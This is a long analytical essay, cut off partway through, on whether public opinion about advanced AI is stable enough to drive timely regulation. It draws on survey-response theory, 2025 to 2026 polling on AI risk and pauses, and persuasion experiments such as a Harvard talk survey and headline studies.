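# Whether Publics Whose Views Are Easily Shifted Can Support Timely Government Action on Advanced AI

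## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Leading AI companies say they are working toward systems that match or exceed human ability. Some researchers and campaigners believe such systems would carry an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many of them want governments to restrict or halt the work by law. Polls show large majorities for some kind of regulation, although most people know little about the subject. The open question is whether such support can get a law passed soon enough to matter.

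### One premise, two conclusions

The question rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Messages easily shift people's views on advanced AI.
2. Governments act when the public wants them to.
3. Action on superintelligence has to come before the danger does.

Campaigners who accept all three can draw the hopeful conclusion that they can build a majority quickly and that governments will follow it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, sets this out as a sequence. Messages about everyday harms draw people into civic action, which makes AI more prominent in politics. That prominence creates "policy demand", which opens the way to regulation.

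The same claim about shiftable views also supports the opposite conclusion. If a few paragraphs can build a majority, a few others can undo it before a legislature votes, and both sides have money to try. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reported an $8 million advertising campaign for AI regulation, paid for by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Build American AI, an industry-backed non-profit, is on the other side. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC had announced $100 million in funds. Ten months later, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported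 that the non-profit had about $50 million in cash and was campaigning for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Such spending is evidence of what the spenders believe about public opinion, but not that the advertisements work.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects trouble even if public interest keeps rising. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes a leading political issue, its politics become volatile and depend more on the general mood about the economy or big companies than on the merits of any policy. He would therefore keep rules that need precision out of public attention for as long as possible. In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that other causes can take over a movement built by campaigners, and that opponents can dismiss it as manufactured, which discredits the support that had already arisen on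 its own.

Sources disagree about how far governments follow the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* states, almost without qualification, that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues more narrowly that opinion rarely produces change by itself and is most effective at blocking it, as when a public backlash helped save Obamacare from repeal. The best AI example fits the narrower view. Leicht credits popular opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike out. A ban on superintelligence would slow an industry, but a legislature would have to pass it, which is harder than blocking a bill. One campaigner's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, lists a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved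 disclosure rules in Washington, and observes that the public has not yet been the organised side.

Persuasion matters so much here because of the premise about timing. Safety law often follows visible harm. Road safety campaigners, for example, can point to the number of deaths as they press for seat belts, then safer car design, then speed limits. Leicht notes that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction in the same way, and he expects that some of the gravest risks may give little clear warning. The public would then have to demand action against something it has not seen. Anyone who expects smaller accidents first has less need of an easily persuaded public, because those accidents would do much to change people's minds.

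### From a message to a law

Between a message and a law lie several steps, and a message can succeed at one and fail at the next:

exposure → belief → concern → policy support → salience → action → law

A person reads an article (exposure), comes to think that companies could build a superintelligence and lose control of it (belief), and worries about that (concern). Policy support goes beyond concern and means agreeing that government should take a specific measure. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the issues people think about and vote on. Action covers signing, protesting, calling an official and voting. These steps can happen in a different order. For example, a protest can raise salience among people who did not attend.

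In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that people's thoughts about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into action. Someone worried about AI may doubt that any law would help, and someone who firmly supports a ban may still choose a candidate based on rents and wages.

Political scientists have extensively studied how people can change their opinions without much effect on their votes. John Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) reviews work by Gabriel Lenz showing that US presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their own partisans to adopt their position on a major issue, but that those partisans then give the new opinion little weight when they vote. Officials may also respond to opinion that no survey has recorded. In 1963, President Kennedy believed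 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but he acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may have been right.

Losses at each step of the chain multiply. Suppose an advertisement reaches one adult in ten and raises support for a ban by eight percentage points among them. National support then rises by 0.8 points. If one in twenty of the new supporters would let the issue decide their vote, the campaign has gained four such voters for every ten thousand adults. These figures are invented, and the campaign would gain more of these voters if the issue became more salient. According to *AI populism's warning shots*, AI was gaining salience among US voters in 2026 faster than any other issue.

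### Why survey answers can move at all

A short text can change people's views on the future of humanity partly because many survey answers do not reflect a settled view. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at Americans who had answered the same questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

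In 1964, Philip Converse reported this kind of instability in repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, where coin-tossing would have produced ten. Converse inferred that a core of people hold firm opinions on a given issue, while many others have none and politely pick an answer more or less at random. His model best fit the answers to an abstract question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. A ban on superintelligence is probably closer to that question than to one about jobs or schools, since few people have ever had to take a position on it.

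Other scholars, including Christopher Achen, replied that people do hold stable attitudes and that their answers vary because they have to fit those attitudes to vaguely worded questions. Zaller and Feldman found this unsatisfying too, because the supposed measurement error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to typical survey questions, and nobody had explained what it consisted of.

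Instability of this kind differs from being easy to persuade. Zaller and Feldman tabulate answers to a question, asked in January and June of 1980, about whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, yet the share in favour barely moved, from about 41% to about 43%, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. A majority can hold steady while many of the people in it change their answers. Something has to push many people the same way at once to build or destroy a majority.

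Zaller and Feldman's explanation allows both for answers that wobble on their own and for answers that are pushed. They argue that most people hold conflicting "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other, and answer from those that come to mind at the moment. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people to talk through a policy question before answering it. On each of three issues, roughly three-quarters of the respondents showed some sign of conflict. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education.

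Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, developed this into a general account of how political messages become opinions, known as the receive-accept-sample model. An MIT lecture by Magazinnik, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, sets out its four axioms:

- **Reception.** The more attention people pay to an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it.
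- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- **Accessibility.** The more recently people have thought about a consideration, the more readily it comes back to them.
- **Response.** People answer by averaging over whatever considerations are then at the top of the head.

### One respondent, before and after a news story

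An interviewer asks Dana, an invented respondent, whether government should halt work on superintelligence until developers prove it controllable and safe. The wording is close to an answer option in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Dana has three reasons to say yes: distrust of large technology firms, a scientist's half-remembered warning, and worry about a daughter's job prospects. Dana also has four reasons to say no: China might build superintelligence first, AI might find new medicines, government bans tend to go wrong, and the chatbot on Dana's phone seems harmless.

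Suppose three of the seven come to mind at random, and Dana sides with the majority of them. Of the 35 possible sets of three, 13 contain at least two reasons for a halt, so Dana's chance of saying yes is 13 in 35, or 37%.

Dana then reads the first half of a news story, in which an engineer warns that nobody knows how to control such a system. A senator's reply comes further down, so Dana never receives it. Dana accepts the warning because it does not clash with Dana's politics in any way that Dana can see. Dana might well have rejected it if it had come from a politician of the party Dana opposes. Dana now has four reasons on each side. If the interviewer calls back straight away, the new reason is certain to be among the three, so Dana needs only one more reason in favor to say yes, and the chance of that is 71%.

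A month later, the warning is one memory among eight and the chance has fallen to 50%. If Dana forgets it, the chance returns to 37%. But suppose that, before Dana forgets, an industry advertisement mentions China. The advertisement contains nothing new to Dana, but it makes the China reason the first to come to mind, so Dana will now say yes only if both of the other reasons favour a halt. The chance is then 29%, lower than at the start, even though Dana now has more reasons for a halt.

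If everyone in a country were like Dana, polls would record 37%, 71%, 50% and 29% support within weeks. Real publics also contain people with nine reasons on one side and none on the other. Their answers would stay the same throughout, because one new reason cannot make up a majority of three. How far a message moves a population therefore depends on how many of its members are balanced like Dana, and that number can only be learned from evidence.

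Zaller still thinks the core of his model is sound, but he has since narrowed its reach. He now believes the 1992 book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains best, which people adopt from political leaders and repeat in surveys. He also thinks it understated the importance of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. If distrust of AI companies is similarly hard to shape, the premise that messages easily shift views is weaker than Dana's case suggests.

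### Information, argument and framing

The news story and the advertisement affected Dana in different ways. This distinction is useful because researchers test several kinds of message, often in combination.

Information is a factual claim that may be new to the reader, for example, that leading companies openly say they are racing toward human-level systems and beyond. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, for example, that nobody should yet build a system more capable than its makers because nobody knows how to control one. Framing presents an issue so that one aspect stands out. The same bill can be presented as a way to protect jobs or to prevent extinction. In Zaller's terms, information and arguments can add considerations, while a pure frame changes which existing ones come to mind. Most real messages combine information, argument and framing.

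Support can therefore shift because people have learned something, which may give them a better-founded opinion than before. It can also shift because they have encountered a new frame, in which case they may know no more than they did, and a rival frame could reverse the shift.

### How to read a survey experiment

Asking people their views before and after they read a message is a weak test of its effect, because other news may reach them in between and the first question may itself make them think about the issue. A survey experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to read different messages. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the messages.

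Zaller and Feldman cite a well-known example from the Cold War. Interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, and 37% said yes. They asked the other half the same question, but only after asking whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, which most favoured. In that half, 73% said yes to communist reporters. These respondents had learned no new facts, but the earlier question had presumably brought fairness to mind.

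The effect was 36 percentage points, which is the difference between the two shares. In relative terms, support almost doubled. A headline that reports a relative increase can make a small effect look large. For example, a rise from 4% to 6% is only two percentage points, but it is a 50% increase.

Many studies ask people to answer on a scale, and scales differ in length. To make results comparable, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If people rate their support for a ban from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25, a message that raises the average by five points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the group that didn't see the message to about its 58th percentile. For yes-or-no questions with a fairly even split, the standard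 deviation is about 50 percentage points, so a five-point shift is roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so a five-point effect could easily be due to chance. An average also hides movement in opposite directions, since a message that wins over 10% of readers and repels 5% has a net effect of five points. Experimenters also show the message to everyone in the group and usually ask their questions minutes later, while it is still fresh. Outside the experiment, many people would never see the message, and those who did would have weeks to forget it or hear a reply.

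## What people say about advanced AI, and how steady the answers are

### The American polls of autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). In the same survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news, which may have raised the 73% figure. Even so, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

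The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes this a better sample than most. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control, but 76% of Democrats thought development was too quick, compared with 54% of Republicans.

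CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that far more people want to slow AI than to stop it, although most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

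Support for AI regulation in general has grown a little. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from early October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among those who said they love AI, 57% wanted more.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters directly about superintelligent AI at the end of September, defining it as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% majority is much smaller than the 86% in favor of safety standards.

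In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Navigator, which lets people pick five issues, found that the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%.

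### One pause, five levels of support

Most of these questions are about whether people like a single proposal. Legislatures choose between proposals, and the answers change a great deal when respondents have to choose too. The best evidence on this is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a policy group that wants stronger oversight of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, using online panels that people volunteer to join. The table compares the survey's results with Quinnipiac's and those of the Future of Life Institute (2025), which polled 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Every row concerns a version of the idea that developers should wait until somebody has shown the technology to be safe.

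| What respondents considered | Share choosing to wait | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
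| Four options on the pace of development, including a stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The same temporary ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

The 82% and the 21% come from the same people on the same two days. Part of the gap reflects a real difference between the proposals, since a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would take effect sooner than a ban on AI smarter than humans. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they see no alternative to it. But the largest part of the gap probably comes from which alternative people were offered. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but when the alternative was a set of required safeguards, including measures to stop AI from evading human control, two-thirds chose the safeguards.

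The institute isolated this effect with a parallel pair of questions on data centres, keeping the wording of the ban identical and changing only the alternative. It found that 57% chose a local ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% did when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency rules, a 19-point difference. The institute interprets support for a ban on more powerful AI as mainly a refusal to leave the technology unregulated.

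An opponent of a ban on superintelligence might break up a majority for it by offering a standards bill, without persuading any voters that superintelligence is safe. Many of the ban's supporters would regard the bill as what they had wanted all along. Opponents of all regulation have a harder task, because support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions and exceeded opposition by at least five to two on each.

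Most respondents supported something close to a licence. 68% preferred a formal review of AI systems, like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a lighter touch. Mandatory safety testing before release was favoured by 71% to 13%. Coordinating with allies on standards had less support, at 55% to 26%, even though it is a much weaker commitment than a treaty under which the United States would give up building something.

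Support for caution falls less than one might expect when a question mentions a drawback, at least if the drawback is general. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll accepted slower development. In Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. However, none of these questions mentions a personal loss, such as a smaller pension or a later cancer drug, and an advertising campaign against a ban could mention both.

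### Which rules, and who should run them

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents chose between two invented proposals for a law, which made them weigh its features against each other. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

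Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. The gaps in favour of government control and of international rules were smaller, at roughly three points each.

Those averages hide large differences between countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favoured international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty on superintelligence would need China and the United States most. However, the proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, and the preference for international rules was strongest for war. People might see superintelligence as more like a weapon than office software, but the experiment did not test this.

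China also had some of the strongest agreement that AI requires regulation, but one of the weakest preferences for safety over innovation. A public can therefore want firm government control of AI without wanting AI development to go slowly. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the US and Britain.

Across the seven countries, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, which counts against the idea that this support rests on ignorance. People who saw AI as a high risk also supported regulation more. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

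Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research institute. Asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a rating of six or more out of ten, and 48% gave a ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships came next, ahead of the US government, even though 72% had rated American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

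The researchers treat "None of the above" as a sign that people have no opinion yet, but some of those answers may reflect distrust. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. When Navigator let people choose three regulators, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% an international organisation. A bill could lose supporters because it has to name a regulator.

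### Polls by campaigners and polls by others

Campaign groups pay for many of these surveys and have an interest in finding large majorities. The Future of Life Institute described its 2025 results as "a clear mandate" for caution. If sponsors were shaping the answers, their polls should differ from university and news organisation polls on similar questions.

The polls differ somewhat. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 59% in the Rutgers poll wanted strict regulation. Similar shares felt more concerned than excited about AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll (56%) and in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) (52%). Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which 37% chose.

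On the speed of development, independent pollsters' results differ from each other about as much as they differ from campaigners' results. AP-NORC's figure was 64%, while a May Economist/YouGov poll, covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, put it at 71%. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI needs to slow down, and an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% preferred slowing it.

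Loaded wording does not always produce high agreement. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, giving biological weapons and blackmail as examples. Only 63% said yes, and 20% were unsure. The 86% support for independent standards, as high as any result in the AI Policy Institute's survey, came from a university survey. The choice of question therefore seems to matter more than who funds the survey. Campaigners can get the number they want by asking about a pause without mentioning standards, and their opponents can get theirs by mentioning standards.

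### Repeated questions

Only a question that stays the same can show whether opinion has changed. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The shares who were more concerned were:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

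According to the questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) varies which of the first two answers people see first, so the order of the options cannot explain the result. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar, and has since stayed within two points through three years of warnings, advertisements and new products.

Other series have moved more recently. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By September the figure was 53%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a lower figure from surveys by Bentley University and Gallup: nearly four in ten, up from 31% the year before. That rise followed two years of improving attitudes. Trust in businesses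 to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the same year, although Gallup (2026) notes that it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Anger and worry about AI have also grown. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried, up seven points from two years earlier. In Britain, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, concluded from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults that attitudes had become more negative over three years.

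National opinion sometimes moves by ten points or more in a year, and lately it has moved toward concern. It has not swung back and forth as Dana's answers did. Growing use of AI has not reversed the trend either. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while pessimism about its effects grew.

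Support for AI rules may also be steadier than the worry about AI that campaigners try to create. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that respondents supported six AI policies, including government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This finding compares different people, so it cannot show what happens when one person stops worrying, but it suggests that a reassuring advertisement could calm people about extinction without much reducing support for a testing bill. The same does not hold for a ban on superintelligence, which makes little sense to people who do not fear superintelligence.

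### Did concern about losing control collapse?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* states that concern about loss-of-control scenarios was "holding steady" at around 60%. Two staff members of the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of AI's risks, helped write the paper. The paper's statement conflicts with a claim in circulation that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in Seismic's data.

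The paper bases its statement about 60% on various polls, not on one question asked repeatedly. Its examples are a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own survey from June 2025, which covered the United States and four European countries. Surveys of different populations can produce similar percentages even if opinion has changed in each population, so these two are weak evidence that concern held steady.

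The evidence for a fall is weaker still, because the claim cannot be traced to any question Seismic asked twice. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the June survey, does contain a figure of 67%, but it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

Polls can easily appear to show a large drop in concern about AI when nobody has changed their mind. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 US adults how concerned they were about AI dominating humans. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% were concerned, including 28% who were "somewhat" concerned. Only 41% were very or extremely concerned. The same respondents also answered a more gently worded question, for which Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports 85%, or 58% without the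 "somewhat" group. Someone who compared the 85% with the 41% would report a 44-point drop, even though the same people answered both questions in the same survey.

Nothing shows that the 67% and the 36% came about this way. But without the wording, answer options and dates of both surveys, the claim gives no reason to think concern fell.

### Level totals and changing people

Pew's figures by age suggest that Americans have not made up their minds about AI, even though the overall share who are more concerned than excited has been flat since 2023. Between 2023 and 2026, that share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The two changes largely cancelled out in the overall figure.

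Individuals within each group can cancel each other out as well, as they did in Zaller and Feldman's question about Russia. Suppose 52 people in a hundred are concerned. By the next survey a quarter of them, 13 people, have stopped being concerned, and 13 of the other 48 have started. The total is still 52%, although 26 people in a hundred have changed their answer. In general, if *p* is the share who are concerned, *a* the fraction of them who stop and *b* the fraction of the others who start, then

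next share = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

and the total stays level whenever *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*. A pollster who questions new people each time sees only the total. Measuring *a* and *b* requires going back to the same people.

Answers about AI are likely to shift a good deal in this way, because many people hold conflicting views about it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 69.5% said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121%, so at least one person in five must have said both. Like Dana, these people could answer a question about regulation either way.

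A message can shift the total among such people without converting many of them. In the invented example, suppose campaigners remind concerned people of their reasons, so that a fifth of them stop being concerned by the next survey instead of a quarter. The total rises from 52% to about 55% in that survey, and settles between 57% and 58% if people keep gaining and losing concern at these rates. Industry advertisements could lower the total by making concerned people slightly more likely to stop being concerned.

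## What facts and arguments about AI danger change

Most campaign messages about AI try to give people new reasons for concern. Researchers have tested such messages using headlines, articles, videos, a public lecture and forecasts of mass job loss. The messages fairly reliably change what people believe about the danger, but they change support for specific laws less often and by less. The largest shifts come from the studies with the weakest designs.

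### Extinction in the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 Americans and Britons. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short lead text. Other groups read headlines about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style or political slant.

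People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was slightly above one point, as is common on such scales, the effect was between 0.2 and 0.25 standard deviations. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That rise could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance across the three experiments.

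The ratings that rose measured how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone could give a higher rating and still expect no catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and asked separately about likelihood in the later experiments, but they found a consistent effect only on capability.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a smaller experiment with longer texts, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles warning that future AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The risks-only article raised perceived risk the most, even though readers found it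 less credible. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave the risk of extinction the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Johanna advises caution about the results because the experiment tested many things without firm hypotheses.

### Before and after, with nothing to compare

Earlier studies used a simpler method, asking people the same question before and after showing them a message. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis did this with 500 Americans and Dutch people for Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Each person saw one news article or video. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI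 x-risk in the news* describes a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023 that also measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the article or video.

Neither study had a control group, and asking the same question twice can bias the second answer. Someone who estimates extinction risk, watches a video about it and then sees the question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find and may answer accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. Georgiadis also counted how many people gave a higher estimate the second time but treated those who gave a lower one as unaffected, so random increases were counted as persuasion.

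A control group that reads nothing does not fully solve the problem, because only people who read a warning can guess its purpose. One remedy is to give the control group something equally educational. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial with a planned 1,500 participants. Some watch a video on how technology can replace workers, others watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and the control group watches one about a theorem in economics. The outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation, but the registration contains no results yet.

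### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analysed the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

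The survey asked attendees how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Attendees chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range, so a few people crossing the 60% line can be enough to move the median from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most attendees (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one.

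Estimates rose most among people who had heard least about the arguments. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 with moderate familiarity, and by 3 among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but 10 people are too few to show that experts resist the arguments or find them weak.

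All these groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with better-informed people. Zaller's model would predict their larger shift, because a new consideration has more effect on people who have few others. But newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have changed how much they thought they had known.

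The audience was also probably interested in the danger already, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Their median estimate was 50% before Soares began, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The survey measured belief and concern but did not ask about any law.

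### Asking people whether they have changed

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans, including 20 friends and family, to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. They took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said their concern had increased, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

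Wilson did not ask for people's views beforehand but asked them afterwards how the text had affected them, which invites people to report an effect. Someone who favoured regulation all along can choose "more supportive" to express strong agreement. At Harvard, where the survey recorded people's actual answers both before and after about an hour of talk and discussion, only a third of the audience gave a higher answer afterwards. The Harvard survey's wide answer ranges would have hidden small shifts, and the two audiences differed, but these factors seem unlikely to account for the gap between Harvard's 33% and Wilson's 79%.

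Wilson also misinterprets the pilot's statistics. Wilson describes a "moderate impact" on concern (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) and a somewhat smaller impact on support for regulation (*f* = 0.176). In this design, *f* measures how far the four texts' average results differ from each other, relative to the spread among readers of the same text. If all four texts had changed every reader's views by the same large amount, *f* would be zero. With a hundred readers and four equally effective texts, chance alone would typically produce an *f* of about 0.18. The pilot therefore provides no good evidence that any text worked better than the others, and no measure of how well they worked overall.

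### When the danger is near

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a stronger test, which measured whether people respond to news that little time remains. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a certain year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth, a control group, got no date.

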